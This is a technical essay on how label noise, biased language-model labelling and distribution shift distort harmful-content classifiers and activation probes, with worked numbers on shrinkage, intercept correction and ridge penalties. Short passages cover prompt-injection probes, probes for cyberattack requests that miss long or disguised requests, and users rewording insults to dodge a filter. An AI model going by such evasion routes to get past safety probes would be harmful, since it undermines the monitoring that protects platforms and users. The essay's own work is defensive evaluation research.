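Teams that are short of human labels often use a language model's instead, but the model's mistakes can also depend on a comment's content. Yue and Vance asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to label the news comments and compared its labels with the crowd's. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. The rate for single human raters rose only from 6% to 10%.

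To test whether the words themselves were responsible, they changed "you" to "they" and adjusted similar words to match. For example, Haiku flagged "You're lecturing a fence post," which no rater had called toxic, but did not flag the edited version.

Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so this bias produced a false trend. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply in the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points in Haiku's. Changing the pronouns removed about two-thirds of the difference.

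They also prove, in line with the noise formula above, that random mistakes multiply the slope of such a trend by 1 − a − b. If the labels are better than guessing, random mistakes can therefore weaken the trend, but only mistakes that vary with depth can create or reverse one. In their example, a labeller catches 80% of toxic comments at every depth but wrongly flags 5% of non-toxic ones at the top of a thread and one percentage point more at each level below. If 10% of comments are toxic at every depth, the share this labeller flags rises by 0.9 percentage points per level.

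Overall agreement is a poor check for this kind of bias. A labeller with a kappa of 0.9, far above what most human raters achieve on toxicity, could still report a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Larger samples did not help. In samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, labels from Haiku and the crowd led to different conclusions about the trend in 70% to 100% of cases.

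The study uses the crowd's judgments as its standard of truth, so it can't detect a bias that the raters share. If most raters misread a dialect, for example, the comparison wouldn't show the error.

### Probes trained on flipped labels

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of label noise in activation probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a language model's activations into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once and many of which have a recognisable meaning. The researchers tested whether probes on these features would beat ordinary probes when data were poor. A probe limited to a few meaningful features might be less able to fit wrong labels.

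One study used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including toxic chatbot conversations, hate speech and offensive language, with training sets of up to 1,024 examples. The researchers flipped a random share of the training labels, at 11 levels from 0% to 50%, and kept the test labels clean. At each level they compared a ridge logistic regression on all the activations of one layer of Gemma-2-9B with a lasso logistic regression on 128 autoencoder features. Averaged over the tasks, the regression on autoencoder features showed no meaningful advantage in AUROC at any noise level. The result was the same with a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

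So ridge on the raw activations is a strong baseline under random label noise. The test doesn't show how much two probes trained on different noisy samples disagree. It also doesn't cover labelling mistakes that depend on the content, because every label had the same chance of being flipped.

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports the opposite result for detecting personal data in customers' messages. Goodfire relabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal data in its training set as the wrong type, such as an address marked as a phone number, and its autoencoder probes did better than ordinary ones. But the task was to classify individual word fragments, and the best probe of each kind used a different classifier, neither of which was logistic regression. The test by Kantamneni and colleagues is closer to classifying harmful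 content.

In their tests with little data or unbalanced classes, Kantamneni and colleagues picked whichever method had the highest AUROC on validation data. In their label-noise tests, where the validation labels could be wrong, they instead fixed the two methods in advance.

When labels are flipped at random, their caution is mostly about variance. With balanced classes and 10% of labels flipped, an AUROC of 0.90 on correct labels becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.82 on the recorded ones. The better method still scores higher on average, but its lead shrinks by a fifth, so validation on a small set will more often lead to the wrong choice of method or penalty strength. If the mistakes depend on content, validation would systematically favour whichever method best reproduces the raters' bias.

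### More raters and soft labels

Having several people rate each comment reduces random mistakes. If three raters each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, their majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time, and 1 − a − b rises from 0.80 to 0.94.

Repeating ratings isn't always the best use of the raters' time. A team that can pay for 600 ratings could rate 200 comments three times each or 600 comments once. Near a probability of 50%, the first plan gives about as much information about the coefficients as 180 correct labels, and the second about as much as 380. A team that only needs a good ranking and has plenty of unlabelled comments should therefore usually rate more comments. A team that needs calibrated probabilities has more reason to repeat ratings, at least on part of the sample, because repeats also show how often the raters disagree.

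Majority votes can make content-dependent mistakes more common. If each rater has a 60% chance of mislabelling a certain reclaimed slur as abuse, a majority vote of three raters will mislabel it 65% of the time, and a vote of nine 73% of the time. Raters who know the dialect would help more than extra raters who don't.

Soft labels record the share of raters who voted for each label instead of reducing the votes to a single label. If three of four raters call a comment abusive, the classifier trains on a target of 0.75. When raters disagree because the policy is unclear, the platform may want to predict this share, and a 90% threshold then means removing only comments that at least nine in ten raters would call abusive. But if the votes contain random mistakes, their average still follows a + (1 − a − b) × P(truly harmful), so soft labels alone don't remove the flattening.

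A team can also ask one rater for a confidence score. *Learning with Confidence* (2024) examines what happens when these scores are miscalibrated, for example because an annotator's probabilities are consistently too high. Miscalibrated scores would add the same kind of error that shrinkage is supposed to correct.

### Correcting the fit

If the team knows a and b, it can put them into the model. Ordinary logistic regression assumes that a comment with probability p of being harmful gets a harmful label with probability p. The corrected version replaces p with

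a + (1 − a − b) × p

and fits the coefficients as before. The predictions for new comments use p itself, so they refer to the true labels. *A General Approach for Simulation-based Bias Correction in High Dimensional Settings* (2020) uses this form for diagnostic tests with known error rates. The correction handles the uneven flattening that no single factor can fix.

However, the correction makes the classifier less stable. For borderline comments with a = b = 0.1, the corrected coefficients vary about 25% more from sample to sample than the uncorrected ones, because the correction enlarges both the signal and the sampling error. A classifier trained on noisy labels seems stable partly because the noise has pushed its predictions towards the average.

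The correction also requires error rates. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) explains that medical methods typically rely on known error rates or on a validation sample, which is a set of cases with correct outcomes. In content moderation, a small validation sample gives a poor estimate of b. If 20 of 200 carefully checked comments are harmful and b is 0.1, the standard error is about 0.07. When several people have rated each item, a statistical model can estimate their error rates from the pattern of agreement, as in the study of animal and vehicle photographs. But if all the raters make the same mistake, the model may treat their answer as correct.

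Recalibrating a classifier requires less information than identifying which labels are wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a method that needs only the average noise among predictions of similar confidence.

A correction for random mistakes can make estimates worse when the mistakes depend on content. When Yue and Vance corrected Haiku's trend using its overall error rates, a and b, the false rise grew from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. The correction divides the slope by 1 − a − b, about 0.46 for Haiku, so it more than doubled a trend that came almost entirely from the bias.

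Researchers have developed other methods mainly for neural networks. Robust losses change the training objective so that examples with apparently wrong labels have less influence. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) found that with some well-known robust losses, accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off or fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. Label correction replaces suspicious labels. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used GPT-4o to relabel influential examples from four datasets, whose 107,800 rows were too many for people to check. According to the paper, GPT-4 can miss hate directed at individuals and misinterpret sarcasm, so the new labels may introduce new content-dependent mistakes.

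### A small set of expert labels

The platform could instead have the people who write its policy label a random sample of comments, and estimate S from those labels. This measures the slope against the intended judgement and allows S to be greater than 1. In the forum example, the slope was 0.83 against the moderators' labels and about 1.2 against the truth. With 50 expert labels, the standard error is about 0.45, which is too large to tell these values apart, and with 100 it is still about 0.3. With 200 it is about 0.2, so an estimate near 1.2 would be some evidence that further shrinkage is a mistake. With 400 it is about 0.16.

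The experts should label a random sample of all the comments the classifier will score, including those on which the moderators agreed. Checking only disputed comments, as in the HateXplain review, would miss mistakes that all the moderators made. Two experts should independently label some of the comments in the sample. If they disagree as often as the moderators did, the policy needs clearer wording before anyone estimates S. The experts would have to repeat the labelling whenever the policy changes.

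Even a perfect estimate of S doesn't change the ranking, so it can't remove the weight on dialect. To remove it, the platform has to use the expert labels to find which features go with the moderators' mistakes, then relabel the affected comments or change the model. Threadsafe, a method by Yue and Vance, does something similar for trends. It uses a language model's scores to choose which comments people should label, then uses those labels to correct the model's predictions. In simulated audits, its 95% intervals were reliable with 250 or more human labels, and 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. Those figures are for a single trend in a whole dataset, and a classifier with many features would probably need more labels.

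## When the content in use differs from the training data

Even perfect labels would describe only the comments that someone labelled. The forum's shrinkage factor of 0.83 corrects for how much a model fitted to 200 reported comments exaggerates the patterns among reported comments in general. It does not correct for any differences between those comments and the ones that nobody reports, or the ones posted next year.

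The bootstrap has the same limit, because it simulates only the random variation from drawing those 200 comments from the pool of reported ones. Suppose the forum starts scoring all comments, and every feature is only 0.7 times as strong a sign of abuse across all comments as it is among reported ones. The best factor is then 0.83 × 0.7 = 0.58, but the bootstrap can estimate only the 0.83. If the moderators label 20,000 reported comments instead of 200, overfitting almost disappears and the bootstrap factor rises to nearly 1, but the best factor for all comments is still about 0.7.

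That example is a kind one, because a single factor would at least work if the forum knew it. Whether it works in practice depends on what has changed:

- The share of harmful posts can change while harmful and harmless posts each look the same as before.
- The content can change, for instance to new topics, languages or formats, while a post with given features remains as likely to be harmful as before.
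- The meaning can change, so that posts with the same features become more or less likely to count as harmful. This happens when a platform rewrites its policy, and also when users reword their posts to avoid a filter.

| What changes | Does a new intercept repair it? | Does a common factor repair it? | When does it take new weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful posts | Yes | No | Never, if nothing else changes |
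| Content | Only if all the new scores are too high or too low by the same amount | Only if the new scores are too spread out or too close together | When the old weights suited only the old mix of posts |
| Meaning or policy | Only if the rule becomes stricter or more lenient for all posts alike | Only if every feature becomes a stronger or weaker sign in the same proportion | When the change affects some features more than others |

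### A changed share of harmful posts

Take a classifier that catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, 99% of its flags are correct. Now suppose that 0.1% of real traffic is harmful. Among 100,000 posts, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, is

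90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%

Rates near 0.1% are realistic. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, while violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%. These are shares of views. If they were shares of posts, the precision of the example's classifier would fall from about 9% to 6% on nudity and rise from about 12% to 16% on violence, with no change to the classifier. Meta credits the fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, so a platform's other filters can also change the share of harmful content reaching a classifier.

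The predicted probabilities need a correction as well. If only the share has changed, Bayes' theorem gives

new intercept = old intercept + log(odds of harm in use) − log(odds of harm in training)

In a balanced training sample, the odds that a post is harmful are 1, so the log odds are 0. If 0.1% of posts in use are harmful, the log odds are −6.9, so the intercept has to fall by 6.9. A post that scored 90% under the old intercept then scores 0.9%, and one that scored 99.9% scores 50%.

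Uniform shrinkage doesn't make this correction, because its last step refits the intercept so that the average prediction matches the share of harmful posts in the training sample, which is 50% if the data are balanced. The shrinkage factor can't make the correction either. Multiplying a positive linear predictor by a positive number leaves it positive, so a post predicted above 50% stays above 50%.

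Shrinkage matters more once the intercept is corrected. The post at 99.9% has a linear predictor of 6.9, which a shrinkage factor of 0.83 reduces to 5.7. After the intercept correction, its probability is 24% with shrinkage and 50% without. When harm is rare, only posts with extreme scores get a substantial probability, and overfitting distorts those scores most.

Unbalanced training data don't always remove the problem. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained their spam probes on many more harmless emails than spam ones, but weighted the examples so that both classes counted equally, and tested on balanced data. This is sensible for comparing AUROCs, but the weighting produces an intercept that suits an inbox in which half the emails are spam.

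A platform that wants to reset the intercept has to estimate the current share of posts that are harmful. Labelling 10,000 random posts would find about ten harmful ones, and the new intercept would have a standard error of about 0.32. Checking posts that the classifier has flagged may require fewer labels. If about 8% of 500 flagged posts are harmful, the platform can calculate the overall share from that figure, with a standard error of about 0.16 for the intercept. This calculation assumes that the classifier still catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which is doubtful if the content of the posts has changed as well as the share that is harmful.

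### Changed content

If a model's weights give correct probabilities for every possible post, those probabilities stay correct when the mix of posts changes. (Its AUROC may still change, because the new posts may be easier or harder to tell apart.) But fitting favours any pattern that happens to separate the training classes, including patterns that have nothing to do with harm.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for a language model in a web page or other material it reads. On the usual test, a classifier given only the text's length and its position in the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection. This fell to 3% to 16% when the researchers added matched harmless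 examples to the training data and changed nothing else. Shrinking all the coefficients by a common factor could not have done this, because it leaves the ranking of texts unchanged, and the harmless look-alikes had to move down relative to real injections.

New weights may not be enough if the probe's design is wrong for the new content. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks averaged its score over the whole prompt. It missed 14% of short harmful requests but 99% of those surrounded by whole code repositories. Averaging over that much text leaves hardly any signal in the score for a factor to enlarge.

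An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each part of a prompt, missed 10% of short requests and 88% of long ones after training only on short prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the miss rate on long requests to about 1%, at 22 times the cost. A new design that finds the highest-scoring stretch of text missed only 3% of long requests after training on short prompts alone. No design was best on every kind of shift, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

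### A threshold set on one dataset

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) separates a change of language model from a change of content. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models, using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models derived from its base model: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model made by distillation (further training on text written by a stronger model).

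The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°.

Thresholds set on one benchmark worked much worse on another. Tsatsos set each base probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. At the default threshold of 50%, they caught 59% to 81%, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

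A lower threshold, or equivalently a higher intercept, could restore the 90% catch rate. But the probes' AUROC for telling OR-Bench's toxic prompts from its alarming-sounding benign ones was only 0.67 to 0.84. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the toxic prompts would mean flagging between 45% and 75% of the benign ones. Flagging fewer benign prompts at the same catch rate would require new weights.

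Errors caused by changing the language model look easier to correct. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but alarming-sounding prompts at the default threshold, although their AUROC on OR-Bench had changed little. The scores had mostly shifted, so a new intercept would probably correct much of the error.

Hospitals have had the same trouble with thresholds. *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19* reports a test of 25 published models on the researchers' own patients, with AUROCs from 0.654 to 0.806. At the cut-offs recommended by their developers, the models caught 15.5% to 100% of deaths and correctly left 1.3% to 98.5% of survivors unflagged, depending on the model.

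### How varied the labelled cases have to be

If changed content usually requires new weights, a team wants to know how many new examples it needs to train them. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The three tasks were to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 kinds of conversation and generally averaged the results over eight resampled draws of the training data at each size.

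Reaching half of the possible improvement took a median of 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for instructions. But when the training and test conversations were of the same kind, 7 to 11 examples were enough for each task. The tasks differed mainly in how much training on one kind of conversation helped with other kinds. The table shows how much of the improvement remained when the training set contained every kind except the one tested.

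| Task | Generated training data | Real training data |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 90% | 76% |
| Following instructions | about 67% | 51% |

For harmful replies, then, leaving a kind of conversation out of the real data cost about a quarter of the improvement. (The true cost may be higher, since Checkervarty decided when to stop training by using real conversations from every source, including the one left out.)

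Resampling does little to reveal how much a probe's performance depends on the kind of conversation. The reported standard errors imply that the average AUROC varied by only about 0.01 to 0.02 between draws, but with 590 generated examples, the harmful-reply probes scored 0.97 on one kind of conversation and 0.74 on another.

Checkervarty suggests a way to budget for variety. A team lists the K kinds of conversation it expects, trains a probe on one kind at a time, and measures its AUROC, T, on the others. The examples needed for one kind are then multiplied by roughly

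1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

With four kinds and a T of 0.86, as for harmful replies, the multiplier is 1.8. If T were 0.5, which is chance level, the multiplier would be 4, and every kind would need its own full set. The formula was within a factor of two on most of the test sets. All the data were balanced, so even a team that covers every kind has to reset its classifier's intercept for real traffic.

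### Changed rules and reworded posts

A policy change can alter the correct label for a post even when the post stays the same. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised the share of views going to videos that break its rules. Suppose a classifier trained before the change gave gambling links a coefficient of zero. Rescaling that coefficient would leave it at zero, so the platform would need new labels to fit a new one. Lowering the threshold would flag more posts of every kind rather than target gambling.

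Labelling can also change without a new policy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in several kinds of measured violation largely to better reviewer training and changed review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. A new intercept may be enough if reviewers become stricter about everything, but the weights have to change if they learn to recognise one kind of bullying.

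When users reword their comments, the problem is harder to repair because rewording removes information. Suppose 1,000 of a forum's 10,000 comments are abusive, and its classifier has one feature, whether a comment contains a listed insult. At first, 800 of the abusive comments contain one, and so do 450 of the 9,000 harmless comments. Then users start misspelling the insults in half of those 800 abusive comments.

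| | Before rewording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of abuse with a listed insult | 64% | 47% |
| Chance of abuse without one | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Correct coefficient | 4.33 | 2.54 |
| Abusive comments without a listed insult | 200 | 600 |

A factor of 0.59 and a new intercept would make both probabilities exactly right again. But the classifier now cannot distinguish 600 abusive comments from 8,550 harmless ones, and the recalibrated version would flag nothing at a threshold of 50%. The forum needs features that capture the new spellings. Users may then switch to other spellings, and Kramár and colleagues found that none of the probes or language models they tested caught every disguised request.

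### Clinical models at new hospitals

Medicine has far better records than content moderation of how models perform in new settings. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) collected 1,603 tests of 469 cardiovascular models on patients from outside the original study. They estimated that a model's AUROC varies between settings with an average standard deviation of 0.055, after allowing for the limited number of patients in each test.

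Even if the standard deviation of a model's AUROC across settings is 0.05, the 95% range for a new setting is at least 0.1 on either side of the model's average. A model that averages 0.70 might score 0.60 at the next hospital, which is poor, or 0.80, which is quite good. Testing it at more hospitals gives a better estimate of the average but doesn't narrow this range. Differences in patients, standard care and how hospitals define the predictors all contribute to the variation. Uniform shrinkage cannot reduce any of it, because it cannot change an AUROC.

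The loss can also be small. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* reports tests on patients from regions left out of the training data. The AUROC of QRISK3, a later version of the British cardiovascular model, fell by 0.008 to 0.012, depending on the disease. A deep-learning model's AUROC fell by 0.022 to 0.044, though it still ranked patients best. Regions that share a record system probably differ less than hospitals in different countries. Similarly, moving a classifier from one English-language forum to another may change the content less than moving it to private messages in another language.

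*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) compares individual predictions from 100 ovarian cancer models that differ only in their random training sample with those from 59,400 models that also differ in method, data and training population. Moderation researchers could use the same comparison to measure how much of the disagreement between two platforms' toxicity classifiers comes from small samples, which is the only part that shrinkage addresses.

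### Ridge when the data shift

The theory doesn't support a general rule that unfamiliar data need a stronger penalty, even though penalised regression can change the weights and so might seem a better defence against shift.

In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) derived the ridge penalty λ that gives the lowest squared error on shifted data. Their results are for linear regression with many features and many examples, so they are only a guide for logistic harm probes. If the true effects are spread randomly and evenly over the features, changed content does not affect the best λ, and a team can tune it on the old data, but Patil and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic. The best λ can be negative when the effects follow other patterns, there are more features than examples, the new data vary mostly along the directions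 that matter for the outcome, and there is little noise.

When the relationship between features and labels changes, a negative ridge penalty can be best even with more examples than features. In one illustration, there are twice as many examples as features, and every true weight is twice as large in the new data as in the old. Ridge multiplies a coefficient by about h/(h + λ), where h is the information the sample contains about that coefficient, so doubling it requires λ = −h/2.

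The researchers also trained a ridge model to predict the value of handwritten digits from real images, then removed some digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the 4s, 0 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. A platform faces a loosely similar situation when its mix of harm types changes.

This does not justify using negative penalties on harm classifiers. In the example with two toxicity scores, h was 78 for the direction the scores share and 2 for the difference between them. A penalty of −1 would multiply the first coefficient by 1.01 and the second by 2, so it would enlarge the noisiest part of the model most. If all the true weights had doubled, multiplying every coefficient by 2 would be a much better correction. Logistic regression with a negative penalty has no finite best fit, because the reward for large coefficients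 grows with their square and eventually outweighs any loss of fit.

The best penalty depends on data the team doesn't have yet. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which the true weights stay the same and only the features' averages shift, yet the best ridge weights change. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) reports that a flexible version of ridge, fitted without adjusting for the new mix, can still be about as accurate as any method. This requires that the penalty is well chosen and that no kind of case is vastly more common in use than in training. A kind of post that is missing from the training sample breaks the second condition.

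### Leaving out one source at a time

A defender of uniform shrinkage could answer that S doesn't have to come from random resamples. A team with posts from several platforms can estimate it like this:

1. Set aside all the posts from one platform.
2. Build a model on the remaining posts, repeating any feature selection and tuning.
3. Score the posts from the platform left out, regress their labels on the linear predictor, and record the slope.
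4. Repeat this for every platform.
5. Use the average slope as S for a model fitted to all the posts.

The groups could also be languages or harm types. Clinical researchers call this procedure internal-external cross-validation and usually use hospitals or studies as the groups. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends it over a single split by region. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* explains how it differs from random splits, which estimate only how reproducible a model's performance is.

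If features are weaker signs of harm on unfamiliar platforms, the slopes will be lower and S will rightly shrink the model more than the bootstrap would. But S applies the same shrinkage to every platform. Suppose the slopes on four platforms are 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.35, which gives an S of 0.65. After shrinkage the slopes are 1.38, 1.15, 0.92 and 0.54. They are better on average, but the predictions are now too cautious on the first platform and still far too extreme on the fourth.

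With few labels, the team can't tell whether the platforms really differ. If it has 200 labels, about 50 per platform, the standard error of each slope is about 0.3, assuming the same spread of scores as for the forum. The four slopes above have a standard deviation of 0.23, so chance alone could explain all their variation.

Leaving out harm types can cause a worse problem. If threats have little in common with the other types, a model trained without them may have a slope near zero on threats. Averaging that slope into S would make the classifier's predictions less confident on harassment, which it handles well, without improving its detection of threats.

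Each platform also needs its own intercept. *Protocol for the development and validation of a Polypharmacy Assessment Score* plans to leave out one medical practice at a time, and still expects the model to need local calibration.

The method cannot account for a platform unlike any in the data. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* gives the same warning about hospitals. Tsatsos tested probes on XSTest by leaving out one group of prompts at a time, and they reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93. The same kind of probe still scored 0.09 to 0.24 lower on OR-Bench, because XSTest's groups resemble each other more than they resemble prompts that other people wrote in a different way.

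The team would get more from the exercise by using it to choose features and penalties as well as S. It could keep the version that catches the most harmful posts on the left-out platforms when every version flags the same share of posts, since that choice can improve the ranking. It could also leave out the most recent month to reveal any rewording that has already begun. No split of the old posts can show how users will respond to the new classifier.
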